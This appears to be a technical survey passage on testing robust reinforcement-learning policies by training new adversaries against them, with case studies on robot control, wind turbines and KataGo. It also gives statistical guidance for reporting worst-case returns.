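An adversary trained from random parameters may find a different strategy from the training adversary's, but it may also take a long time to find an effective one. Starting from the training adversary's parameters takes less compute, and if the tester keeps the best version, the result will be at least as strong as the training adversary, apart from noise. However, this approach tends to refine an attack that the policy has already trained against.

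Starting the new adversary from an early checkpoint of the training adversary is a compromise between starting from scratch and starting from the final version. The early checkpoint has some skill at using its forces, but it learned that skill when the policy had other weaknesses, so further training may find different attacks. It could also reveal that the policy has forgotten how to resist attacks it met early in training.

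It is sensible to train several new adversaries from random initializations and one from a copy of the training adversary. If only the copy finds a damaging attack, the others probably explored too little. If the randomly initialized adversaries do better, the training adversary was stuck at a weaker attack.

### Learning algorithm and search

Testers usually train observation attacks with PPO, which makes a few updates from each batch of runs and then discards the batch. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for both SA-RL and PA-AD, with separate adversaries for each policy. Reddi and colleagues use SAC, which reuses stored experience and so suits a slow simulator. SAC also gives the adversary a bonus for acting randomly. This pulls the adversary away from the best response, so the tester should reduce the bonus toward the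 end of training.

If the simulator can save and restore its state, the adversary can also search during the run. At each step it tries several disturbances in copies of the simulator, each containing the frozen policy, and applies the one that led to the lowest return. The copies must draw new random numbers, because repeating the real run's draws would reveal future random outcomes to the adversary, which is normally against the rules.

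*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tests both search and reinforcement learning as adversaries in a seven-player board game. Each adversary played against six copies of a network trained to imitate human players. An even match gives each player a score of 14.3%. The adversary that searched one turn ahead for its best move scored 69.3%, and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored at least 54%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the network chose its moves more randomly against the trained adversary. Search is still a useful check on a trained adversary, because it takes no training beyond the models it relies on.

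### Budget and stopping

Attacking a policy can be as hard as learning the original task, so it is reasonable to give each new adversary at least as much training as the policy had. Reddi and colleagues train each player for up to 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, or half a million steps in total. A new adversary trained for a tenth of that would be a weak test. Tests with thousands of adversaries leave little computation for each. Andam and colleagues used about 8,300 CPU-hours per robot on six methods, or less than 40 CPU-minutes per adversary.

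The tester should choose the stopping rule in advance. One option is to train the adversary for at least the policy's training budget, measure the return at regular intervals, and stop when the average of the latest five measurements is no longer clearly below the average of the previous five. Single measurements are too noisy to compare. If returns have a standard deviation of 400 and each measurement uses 100 runs, the difference between two measurements has a standard error of 57, so a real fall of 50 points could easily be missed. Averaging five measurements at a time reduces the standard error of the difference to 25.

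Testers usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest measured return. With the same noise, the lowest measured return among 20 equally good checkpoints would be about 75 points too low by chance. The new episodes in step 5 remove this bias.

### Current practice in disturbance games

Papers on adversaries that push robots often follow this procedure but describe it only briefly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, present a method that trains several value networks in parallel to make adversarial training more stable. After training, they froze each policy and trained a dedicated adversary against it. These are the average returns over five random seeds, with the reported spread:

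| Task | RARL | QARL (Reddi and colleagues) | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 |
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Hopper-Hop | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 |

UACER leads on all four tasks, although its lead on Cheetah-Run is within the noise. The 2025 paper calls the spreads standard errors, but they must be standard deviations. These tasks never give negative rewards, so the standard error of five returns can't exceed their mean, yet one reported spread is 189 on a mean of 111. The same team's 2026 paper repeats some of the figures and labels the spreads standard deviations. On Walker-Run, UACER's lead over RARL is 3.7 standard errors if the spreads are standard deviations, but 1.7 if they are standard errors.

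Neither paper gives a training budget or a stopping rule for the final adversary. Both describe "continuing" to train an adversary, so it is unclear whether the final adversary started from the one used in training or from scratch. Both follow the protocol of Reddi and colleagues, who used 10 seeds and 15 tasks but also gave no budget. Readers therefore can't tell whether a high return reflects a robust policy or an adversary whose training stopped too early.

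The spread doesn't settle this either, because it mixes differences between policies with differences between adversaries. QARL's 111 ± 189 on the cartpole task means some policies earned hundreds of points and others almost nothing. The policies with high returns may have been robust, or their adversaries may have failed. Training several adversaries against each policy would help separate these two explanations.

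Both papers also omit the attack on plain SAC, which trains without an adversary. The 2025 paper leaves SAC out of the table because it has no adversarial component, and the 2026 paper lists SAC's return without disturbances instead. But the attack doesn't require a policy trained with an adversary, and running it on plain SAC would show how much protection adversarial training provides.

### When the policy is too slow to attack

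Some policies act too slowly for an adversary to train against them. Gray and colleagues' strongest Diplomacy program, SearchBot, searches before every move and needs at least a minute per turn. A million turns would take nearly two years on one machine.

A network was trained to imitate SearchBot's moves in recorded games that SearchBot played against itself. This clone needs only one pass through the network per turn. An exploiter that started from the clone's parameters and trained against six copies of the clone scored at least 42%.

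The 42% applies to the clone, not to SearchBot. Gray and colleagues expect SearchBot to be much harder to exploit, because the clone is a weaker player and imitation errors create new weaknesses. Two of the world's best human players averaged only 5.7% against six copies of SearchBot, though over just 35 games. SearchBot could in principle be easier to exploit than the clone, since the clone may lack a weakness that SearchBot shows only in positions missing from the recorded games.

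A tester can get a valid result by running the finished adversary against the original policy. A few hundred test runs use far fewer resources than training, and their average return is an ordinary found return for the original policy. If the attack fails against the original, the tester can record how the original acts in these runs, retrain the clone on the new data and try again.

### Signs that the test has failed

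It helps to attack an unprotected policy first. Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary lowered the return of an ordinary Ant policy from 5,687 to −872. If a new adversary barely lowers the return of a similar policy, the setup probably has a bug.

The new adversary should also reduce the policy's reward below what it earns undisturbed or under random disturbance. Even designed attacks can fail to do this. One of Zhang and colleagues' more robust Ant policies earned 4,292 undisturbed, 4,986 under random noise and 4,805 under an attack guided by a value network, so both disturbances seemed to help it. But a learned adversary reduced the same policy's reward to 2,511.

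If a new adversary does no better than the training adversary, the policy may be robust, or both adversaries may be stuck. If a simpler attack lowers the return further than the new adversary does, the new adversary has clearly failed. This happens often. Robust Sarsa, a simpler attack, found the lowest return in 10 of the 18 cases that Andam and colleagues tested. Against the PA-ATLA policy on Walker2d, it cut the return to 1,624, at least 2,100 points lower than any of the 1,896 SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries did.

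Wide disagreement between seeds is another sign that adversaries have fallen short of the worst case. Each policy has only one worst-case return, V(π), so if adversaries trained against the same policy differ by more than sampling error, all but the strongest fell short. Suppose four adversaries lower the return to 710, 700, 690 and 420. The first three are at least 270 points above the worst case, and since only one in four found the better attack, there may be an even stronger one that none of them found. More seeds are needed before anyone treats 420 as the worst case.

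If the policy's return is still falling when training stops, the adversary needs more training. If the budget has run out, the tester should publish the training curve with the result so that readers can see how fast the return was falling.

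## Policies that looked robust until new adversaries were trained

The easiest way to show that a policy's own adversary fell short of the worst case is to test the policy against adversaries from other training runs. Vinitsky and colleagues trained policies and adversaries from several random seeds, then swapped the adversaries between policies. Each adversary added its own action to the policy's action, and the limit on the adversary's action was a quarter of the limit on the policy's.

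Policies trained with a single adversary got high returns against that adversary but did very badly against adversaries from any other seed, even though all the adversaries obeyed the same limits. Policies trained with three adversaries did well against adversaries from every seed.

Swapping adversaries between runs needs no further training, and ten runs provide 100 pairings to test. But an adversary from another run has never trained against the policy it is testing, so even the lowest return in such a test is only an upper limit on V(π). That limit was low enough to show that the policies trained with one adversary weren't robust. For the policies trained with three, it doesn't show how much damage an adversary could do if it were trained specifically against them.

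The test was also easier on the three-adversary policies. Every run used the same total number of simulator steps, so each of the three adversaries learned from about a third of the data. The published comparison averages the returns under all three, which can hide a damaging adversary. For example, returns of 3,000, 3,000 and 600 average 2,200.

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the three adversaries may have been weaker, but argue against this using a separate test on robots with altered friction and no adversary. On Hopper, policies trained with three adversaries averaged 1,598, compared with 913 for one adversary. The gains were much smaller on HalfCheetah (6,046 against 5,664) and Ant (3,272 against 3,206). Even on Hopper the benefit was uneven. In three of the eight friction settings, the three-adversary policies earned only about 600, while policies trained on randomly varied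 friction and mass earned about 1,700. Training with several adversaries probably did help, but the swap results do not establish worst-case performance.

### A learned adversary against policies trained to resist attack

Zhang and colleagues (2021) used SA-RL to train new adversaries against each frozen policy. They compared these adversaries with five earlier attacks that falsify observations within the same limits. Each cell in the table below gives the lowest average return under the earlier attacks, followed by the return under the learned adversary.

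| Robot | Standard policy | Trained against a critic attack | SA-PPO | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 794 → 636 | 1,219 → 291 | 1,130 → 1,076 | 1,679 → 976 |
| Walker2d | 1,336 → 1,086 | 1,713 → 733 | 3,668 → 2,908 | 2,571 → 2,213 |
| Ant | 268 → −872 | 1,289 → −672 | 3,412 → 2,511 | 842 → 33 |
| HalfCheetah | 489 → −660 | 1,465 → 447 | 3,283 → 3,028 | 2,170 → 2,709 |

The critic attack uses the gradient of a value network to find a harmful reading. SA-PPO penalizes a policy for changing its action when its reading changes slightly.

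The learned adversary made the standard Ant and HalfCheetah policies run backward, and it also lowered the scores of policies trained to be robust. ATLA's return on Hopper was 42% lower than under the earlier attacks, and SA-PPO's return on Ant was 26% lower.

On Hopper, the learned adversary also reversed the ranking of the standard policy and the policy trained against the critic attack. Under the earlier attacks, the standard policy's worst-case return was 794 and the adversarially trained policy's was 1,219. Under the learned adversary, the standard policy earned 636 and the adversarially trained policy 291. Walker2d shows the same reversal, though less clearly, because returns there varied a lot between episodes.

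ATLA on HalfCheetah is the exception in the table. Robust Sarsa, an earlier attack, reduced its return to 2,170, while the learned adversary reduced it only to 2,709. The full results cover seven kinds of policy on four robots. The learned adversary found the lowest return in 23 of the 28 cases, and Robust Sarsa did in the other five. In four of those five, the policy had trained against a learned adversary of the same kind.

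The learned adversary may have done better partly because it had more attempts. Its figure is the lowest from 100 to 200 adversaries per policy, while Robust Sarsa had 30 attempts. The shortfall is real either way, but the comparison between attack methods is less fair.

### KataGo and the cyclic attack

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most thorough test of this kind. The policy is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. The adversary is its opponent, and the return is KataGo's win rate.

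KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The December 2023 version reaches a superhuman level at about 64 visits. More visits make KataGo stronger but slower. In a test, the same network with a different number of visits counts as a different policy.

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), had trained an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring around a group of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. This "cyclic attack" won 97% of games against the 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 search visits per move.

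Tseng and colleagues used the same training method. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of the program and learns only from its own moves. When its search reaches the program's turn, it queries the program's network for a move, but it never reads the weights or takes gradients through them. Training begins with the program at very few search visits, and the number rises once the adversary wins enough games, usually 75%.

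KataGo's developer had already tried to fix the weakness. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, started from positions taken from the cyclic attack. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. A tester who used only that adversary would have concluded that the defense worked.

Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended program. The adversary's win rate rose from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defense had used. Its new strategy differed only slightly from the old one.

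Another adversary started from a checkpoint saved before the cyclic attack had developed. It found a new attack, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The developer defended KataGo against both attacks by adding positions from them to its training. By May 2024 the refined cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built an unusually large ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its additional training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then.

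### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developer responded to attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defense, similar to RARL, that alternated between training the adversary and training the program for nine long rounds. The program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its strength in ordinary play.

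Each program quickly learned to beat the previous round's adversary, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. After nine rounds, the final program also beat all the earlier adversaries. It remained clearly superhuman, although slightly weaker than the original KataGo in normal games.

Then they trained new adversaries against the final program. One of them started from the early checkpoint and had no access to the programs from the intermediate rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much compute as the program. These are the main results, including those for KataGo's own defense:

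| Program | Adversary | Adversary's compute, as a share of the program's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Refined cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | From the early checkpoint | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
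| After nine rounds | From the original cyclic adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| After nine rounds | From the round-eight adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |

The compute shares include the training that each adversary inherited from its starting point, so the refined cyclic adversary's share is 13% here, compared with 8% for the additional training alone. The 8% is also a share of the defense's compute, not the whole program's.

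The defense partly worked, since two of the three adversaries that attacked the final program almost stopped winning when the program searched more, and the third needed much more compute than the others. The original adversary, by contrast, still won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo at 10 million visits. More search also slows every training game, so an adversary that needs to train at high search takes a lot of compute to train.

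For the final program at 4,096 visits, though, a tester with only the two weaker adversaries would have reported a worst-case win rate of about 95%. The third adversary brought it down to 41%, so the other two had each missed a further drop of at least 54 percentage points. Both had also stopped improving by the end of their training, which a tester could easily have mistaken for convergence.

The adversary that continued from round eight was the best at high search, and the one that started from the early checkpoint took the least compute to succeed at low search. These are single runs, but they support the earlier advice to use both kinds of starting point. Starting from a strong player didn't help. When Tseng and colleagues initialized an adversary with KataGo's own network, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, and they gave up on it.

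Researchers also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the weakness came from the type of network. The original cyclic adversary won only 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. After further training against that program, the adversary won 78%, even though the program was using 65,536 visits.

### When a stuck adversary makes a program look better

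In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did badly against the program it was trained to attack when that program used at least 16 visits. Anyone who judged each program by its own adversary would have rated the programs from these rounds the most robust.

Tseng and colleagues think the adversaries were stuck in local optima, refining the first attack that worked a little. Their main evidence is that the round-nine adversary beat every program from the earlier rounds, including these three, even at 4,096 visits, so damaging attacks had existed all along. The adversaries in rounds six and eight also had little training. They got about 300 GPU-days each and never advanced beyond 16 visits, while the round-nine adversary got about 1,000 and reached 512.

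The results can't rule out that the three programs were harder to attack, in the sense that a good attack took longer to find. But the programs' worst-case win rate was much lower than their own adversaries had found. Running the latest adversary against every saved program would have revealed this and required only some test games.

Training progress was also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search, so Tseng and colleagues don't treat a plateau as proof that no better attack exists.

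KataGo's developer gave a similar explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study. Ring positions vary greatly in their size, what is inside the ring and the status of the surrounding groups. KataGo learns them poorly because they are rare when it plays against itself. Any one adversary finds one or two of the resulting flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and training gives it little incentive to find the others, so fixing the flaws it found leaves the rest in place.

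This also means that testing a program against an adversary trained on a different program can make it look more robust than it is. The refined cyclic adversary, which had trained against the December 2023 KataGo, won 5% of games against the program from round nine. The adversary that started from the early checkpoint and beat the round-nine program won 4% against KataGo at 256 visits. Both programs would have looked robust on these tests alone, but each lost most of its games to adversaries trained against it.

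Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defending programs took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. Most developers of robust policies split their computation far more evenly between the two, which may partly explain why their training adversaries fall short of the true worst case.

### Every controller against every adversary

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to a disturbance problem in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. They simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine slows the wind reaching the rear one, so a controller can increase their total power by turning the front turbine slightly to steer its wake aside. The adversary falsifies the sensor readings, for example by up to 10 degrees of wind direction and 4 m/s of wind speed. The return is the power gained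 or lost relative to a baseline without steering.

Quick and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the "Arms Race", each new controller trains only against the latest adversary. In the second scheme, the controller trains against an adversary chosen at random from all the earlier ones. In the third, the controller and adversary learn at the same time. Within each scheme, they tested every controller against every adversary. They then tested the best controllers from each scheme, along with a controller trained on random sensor errors, against the strongest adversaries from all three.

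In their worst pairings, the best Arms Race controller still gained 7.9% over the baseline, while the controller trained on random errors lost 39%. In one attack, the adversary made the rear turbine's power reading drop to zero, which led the controller trained on random errors to turn the turbines so far that real ones would probably have broken.

However, the 7.9% is a rather favorable found return, the lowest over a handful of selected adversaries in five wind conditions. Quick and colleagues chose the controller because it did best on average against the adversaries they already had, and they didn't train new ones against it. In the Arms Race, the adversaries consistently beat the controllers they had trained against, and few of the controllers gained power against a broad range of adversaries. A new adversary trained against the chosen controller might well turn the gain into a loss.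 Quick and colleagues also warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

The full grid showed that in two of the three schemes, later adversaries did less damage than the first one to a conventional controller that calculates its angles from a physical model. Training had made them forget an attack that still worked, which testing with only the latest adversary would have missed. Some of the trained controllers also forgot how to produce good power with accurate sensors.

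In the Go study, later programs and adversaries did well against all earlier opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the programs kept this ability because their training data still included games from every previous round. The Arms Race controllers had no such record of earlier opponents. A tester should therefore save adversaries throughout training and try all of them, since the last one may not be the most damaging.

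### Walking robots and a planetary lander

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked controllers for a four-legged robot. One was among the most robust available, and a team had used it in a DARPA underground robotics competition. A learned sequence of small sensor errors could destabilize it even on flat ground.

They rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall, not for lowering its return. A walking robot's reward depends mostly on how well it tracks the requested speed, so the adversary that lowers return the most might just slow the robot down. Rewarding falls makes sense if falls are what matter, but the result then estimates the worst-case risk of falling, and a tester shouldn't report it as a worst-case return.

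In a simpler experiment, Shi and colleagues first trained an adversary that could push the robot forward or backward, but sideways in only one direction, with up to 100 newtons along each axis. It learned to knock the robot over. After they trained the controller against these pushes, a new adversary that could push in both sideways directions knocked the robot over again, mostly by pushing from the other side. The second failure shows that the controller hadn't learned to resist pushes it wasn't trained against. Because the second adversary had pushes available that the first did not, the failure doesn't show that the first adversary missed anything.

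In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), a simulated lander trained under random disturbances and soon recovered nearly all of its original performance. A learned adversary restricted to the same limits then made its landings less precise. A policy trained against that adversary landed more precisely under it, but this doesn't show whether the policy can resist other adversaries.

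### From board games to disturbances

Much of what happened in Go can happen to any adversary that learns against a frozen policy. Two practical difficulties in the Go study would also be familiar to someone testing a robot:

- Some adversaries won far more often in training than in evaluation, because KataGo chose its moves with slightly different settings in the two. Matching the settings removed most of the gap.
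- The gift adversary learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the training software scored the unfinished position. At one point 59% of its games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues had to count such games as losses, and then penalize them more heavily than ordinary losses, before it stopped.

The compute figures are much harder to apply to other systems. An adversary trained with 5% of KataGo's compute still takes 1,401 GPU-days, because KataGo's own training used so much. The vision transformer had far less training, and the adversary that beat it used 467% of its training compute. For a robot policy that trains in a few hours, 5% of the policy's training compute would probably be far too little.

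More search gave KataGo some protection, but most robot policies can't use this defense because they choose each action with a single pass through a network. They are most comparable to KataGo with very little search, and at four visits every program in the study was still vulnerable.

Avoidable failures are also easier to tell from unavoidable ones in Go. If two players take each color equally often, neither has an advantage, so the best worst-case win rate any policy could secure is 50%. A program that wins only 19% of its games against some adversary is therefore at least 31 percentage points below that. Human amateurs can defend against these attacks easily once they understand them. For a robot, V* is unknown, and a low return under a new adversary may mean only that the permitted forces are too strong for any policy.

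Finally, Go has no limit on the size of the disturbance, since the adversary may play any legal move. The closest equivalent is the size of the board. On boards smaller than 11 × 11, none of the adversaries won with its characteristic attack, and the one that started from the early checkpoint and attacked the round-nine program needed a board of at least 15 × 15. The adversaries had trained mostly on full-size boards, so better attacks on small ones may exist. Still, Tseng and colleagues expect defense to be easier when there are fewer possible games. By the same reasoning, a robot policy may be truly robust to small pushes even if new adversaries keep defeating it with large ones, so a tester should attack it at several force limits.

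## Tuning the test adversaries and reporting the worst result

How much damage an adversary learns to do also depends on its hyperparameters, such as its learning rate. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a test of six robust training methods on three simulated robots. They searched far more hyperparameter settings than previous researchers had, training 2,328 adversaries against each policy. Previous tests of the same kind typically used 30 to 200, and Wu and colleagues used one dedicated adversary per policy in the force-disturbance tests described earlier.

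### 2,328 adversaries for each policy

The adversaries falsified sensor readings. For each of three attacks, Andam and colleagues listed a few values for every setting, trained an adversary with each combination (a grid search), and repeated this with three random seeds.

| Attack | Settings varied | Combinations | Adversaries | CPU-hours per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | Learning rate, robustness penalty, speed of target updates | 144 | 432 | 172 |
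| SA-RL | Two learning rates, randomness bonus, initial noise, output squashing | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | Two learning rates, randomness bonus, clipping range, activation function | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |

The CPU-hours come from *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by the same team. They total 1,382 per policy, or about 8,292 per robot for the six methods. Robust Sarsa took 12% of that time but was often the strongest attack, so it makes sense to run it first.

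Four of the six methods appeared earlier: ATLA, PA-ATLA, WocaR and SA-Reg (the penalty used in SA-PPO). Radial trains on a pessimistic version of the usual loss, in which false readings make good actions as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible. Advis, the team's own method, reweights ordinary training runs to estimate what the policy would have earned under attack. Each cell gives the undisturbed return, then the lowest return under any of the 2,328 adversaries.

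| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah, WocaR has the highest return without an attack and the lowest under attack. On Walker2d, the three policies with the highest returns without an attack have the lowest returns under attack. A tester who used only the 600 SA-RL adversaries would have reported a return of 4,701 for PA-ATLA on Walker2d instead of 1,624.

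### Settings that work on one policy and fail on another

The evidence that good settings rarely carry over between policies comes from PA-AD. Andam and colleagues trained one PA-AD adversary with each of the 432 combinations against each of six policies and listed the strongest 5% for each policy, about 22 combinations. The lists had low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that share four combinations score 4/40, or 0.1.

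Luck may explain part of this mismatch. If the same settings produce a strong adversary with one seed and a weak one with the next, two searches against the same policy would also give different lists. Comparing lists between seeds for a single policy would show how much of the mismatch is luck. Whether or not luck plays a part, a few settings copied from an earlier paper are a poor test of a new policy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave the same warning about image classifiers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, because researchers had tuned the default settings of published attacks on older defenses.

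A full grid search takes a lot of compute, so Andam and colleagues tried drawing settings at random from the same ranges. They tested 7, 14, 28 and 56 random combinations for Robust Sarsa attacks on PA-ATLA policies. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the grid, although the larger ones came closer.

The grid had 144 combinations and the random searches had 105 in total, so the comparison doesn't show that a grid is better. Even if random settings were just as good, the strongest of all 249 would come from the grid 58% of the time. Random search has the advantage that a tester can stop whenever the budget runs out and still say how thorough the search was. With 59 random combinations, there is a 95% chance that at least one is among the strongest 5% within the ranges searched. The same chance of finding one in the strongest 1% requires 299. Even an adversary in the strongest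 1% may fall far short of the worst case if no settings in those ranges produce a strong adversary.

### Comparison with earlier scores

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced WocaR and tested it alongside the four other older methods. Their lowest returns differ greatly from the new ones:

| Policy | Test in 2022 | Test in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
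| WocaR, HalfCheetah | 6,032 → 4,269 | 5,666 → −89 |
| WocaR, Walker2d | 4,156 → 2,722 | 6,403 → 185 |
| PA-ATLA, Walker2d | 4,178 → 2,248 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| Radial, HalfCheetah | 4,724 → 2,674 | 4,054 → 4,028 |

The larger search may explain part of the difference from Liang and colleagues' results, since they trained only 100 adversaries for each of SA-RL and PA-AD and 30 for Robust Sarsa, but something else must have changed as well. Of the 15 lowest returns reported in both tests, three went up, and adding adversaries can't raise the lowest return of the same policy.

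Andam and colleagues used a newer version of the simulator, and small feedforward networks where WocaR, ATLA and PA-ATLA had used recurrent ones. They also rewrote all the code, partly because they had found an error in the original SA-Reg program that later programs had inherited. They reported the most robust policy they found, whereas Liang and colleagues reported one of medium performance out of 30 training runs.

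The most important change was probably removing the SA-Reg penalty. WocaR, ATLA and PA-ATLA had all included a version of it, and Andam and colleagues left it out to measure what each method contributes alone. In a companion paper, they put it back into WocaR and tested it against the same number of adversaries. The lowest return rose from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah, from 596 to 1,151 on Hopper and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. The −89 is therefore good evidence about WocaR without the penalty, but very weak evidence against the version published in 2022. The test without the penalty does cast doubt on an earlier finding by Liang and colleagues, who had also removed the penalty from WocaR and still found it more robust than ATLA on Hopper. In the new test, WocaR scored 596 there and ATLA 869.

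The strongest type of attack also changed. When Sun and colleagues tested PA-ATLA on Walker2d in 2021, PA-AD was the strongest of the three learned attacks and Robust Sarsa was the weakest, leaving the agent with a return of 3,966. In 2026 Robust Sarsa was the strongest by a wide margin. Anyone who had dropped it because of the 2021 results would have missed the most damaging attack.

### Limits of the study

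The scores are biased upward because Andam and colleagues used the same adversaries to choose the policies and to grade them. For each method, they trained policies with many different settings and discarded those with a poor undisturbed return. They tested the remaining policies against 20 randomly chosen adversaries and discarded those that did poorly. They then ran the full set of attacks on the policies that were left, took the lowest return for each, and reported the highest of these. This selection favors policies for which the adversaries happened to fall short of the true worst case.

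After choosing the policy, a tester can reduce the bias by training another set of adversaries with new seeds and newly drawn settings. The second set can be smaller than the first. It removes the effect of luck in the first set, but not the effect of a weakness that both sets share.

The team's own method, Advis, came first on all three robots, though it led Radial by only 83 points on HalfCheetah. The team also implemented all the competing methods and removed a penalty that several of them relied on. With the penalty, WocaR and Radial both beat Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Radial scored 4,614 on HalfCheetah and 3,977 on Walker2d, compared with 4,111 and 2,155 for Advis. Advis still leads on Hopper and might also improve with the penalty, so these figures don't show which method is best.

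Each score also describes a single policy. The published spreads cover only variation between episodes, so they don't show how much the worst case would vary across training runs of the same method. The scores are interquartile means, so they only approximate the expected returns that define the worst case.

### Mean, median, minimum and CVaR

With thousands of results per policy, the ranking can depend on the summary statistic. Andam and colleagues compared five policies under 432 PA-AD adversaries. The policy with the best mean and median return failed catastrophically under some adversaries, while another policy never did.

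The mean measures how the policy does against an adversary with settings drawn at random from the tester's list, which few people would want to know. It rises if the tester adds useless settings to the list. Sun and colleagues ranked policies by their average over five attacks, one of which was random noise. On Walker2d, SA-PPO had a higher average than ATLA (3,259 compared with 3,178) but a lower minimum (1,042 compared with 1,224).

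Andam and colleagues recommend reporting both the minimum return and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average return under the strongest few percent of adversaries. Suppose a tester trains 100 adversaries against each of two policies. Policy A gets a return of 4,000 against 95 of its adversaries and 200 against the other five. Policy B gets 3,000 against all of its adversaries.

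| Summary | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Mean | 3,810 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, strongest 20% | 3,050 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, strongest 10% | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, strongest 5% | 200 | 3,000 |
| Minimum | 200 | 3,000 |

Policy A looks better until the summary is limited to the strongest tenth of adversaries. The ranking also changed on Walker2d, where Advis beat SA-Reg on CVaR for the strongest 2% of adversaries or fewer, and SA-Reg was ahead for larger shares.

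The minimum is the right summary for a claim about the worst case. A policy's true expected return against any adversary is an upper limit on V(π), and the lowest such return gives the tightest limit. CVaR is also an upper limit, but it is looser and depends on how many weak adversaries the tester included. If the tester trained another 100 adversaries against policy A and each left it a return of 4,000, the 5% CVaR would rise from 200 to 2,100, while the minimum would stay at 200.

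CVaR over adversaries, the average result for the strongest few percent of them, is still useful for judging how easily an attacker could find a damaging strategy. A policy that only one adversary in 2,000 can break may be safe enough against an attacker with few attempts. This average is also less sensitive to a single lucky measurement than the worst result is. The term CVaR more commonly refers to the average over the worst episodes under one fixed adversary, which measures the risk from chance events.

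### Noise in the lowest estimate

As with checkpoints, the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low by chance. Suppose 20 adversaries are equally strong, and each leaves a true mean return of 500. Returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 200, and the tester measures each adversary over 50 episodes. Each average then has a standard error of 200/√50 ≈ 28. The lowest of 20 such averages falls about 1.87 standard errors below the true mean, so on average it is

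500 − 1.87 × 28.3 ≈ 447.

No adversary in the set brings the return down to 447. If the true worst case is 500, it would be false to report that the worst-case return is at most 447. This error makes the policy look worse than the evidence supports, while an adversary that falls short of the true worst case makes it look better, but there is no reason for the two effects to cancel.

The remedy is to separate choosing the adversary from measuring it:

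1. Measure every adversary over a first batch of episodes and choose the one with the lowest average.
2. Freeze that choice, run 1,000 new episodes with it, and discard the first batch's figure.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the new average to get a one-sided 95% upper limit.

In the example, the new average will be close to 500. Its standard error is 200/√1,000 ≈ 6.3, so the one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 × 6.3 ≈ 10. The tester can state with 95% confidence that the worst-case return is at most about 510.

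This statement holds even if noise led the tester to pick the wrong adversary. An adversary with a true mean of 520 would give a limit of about 530, which is less informative but still correct. To guard against a poor choice, the tester can test the best five adversaries in the second round, calculate a 99% limit for each and report the lowest. The chance that any of the five limits is wrong is at most 5%. In the example, each limit would be about 15 points above its adversary's average, instead of 10.

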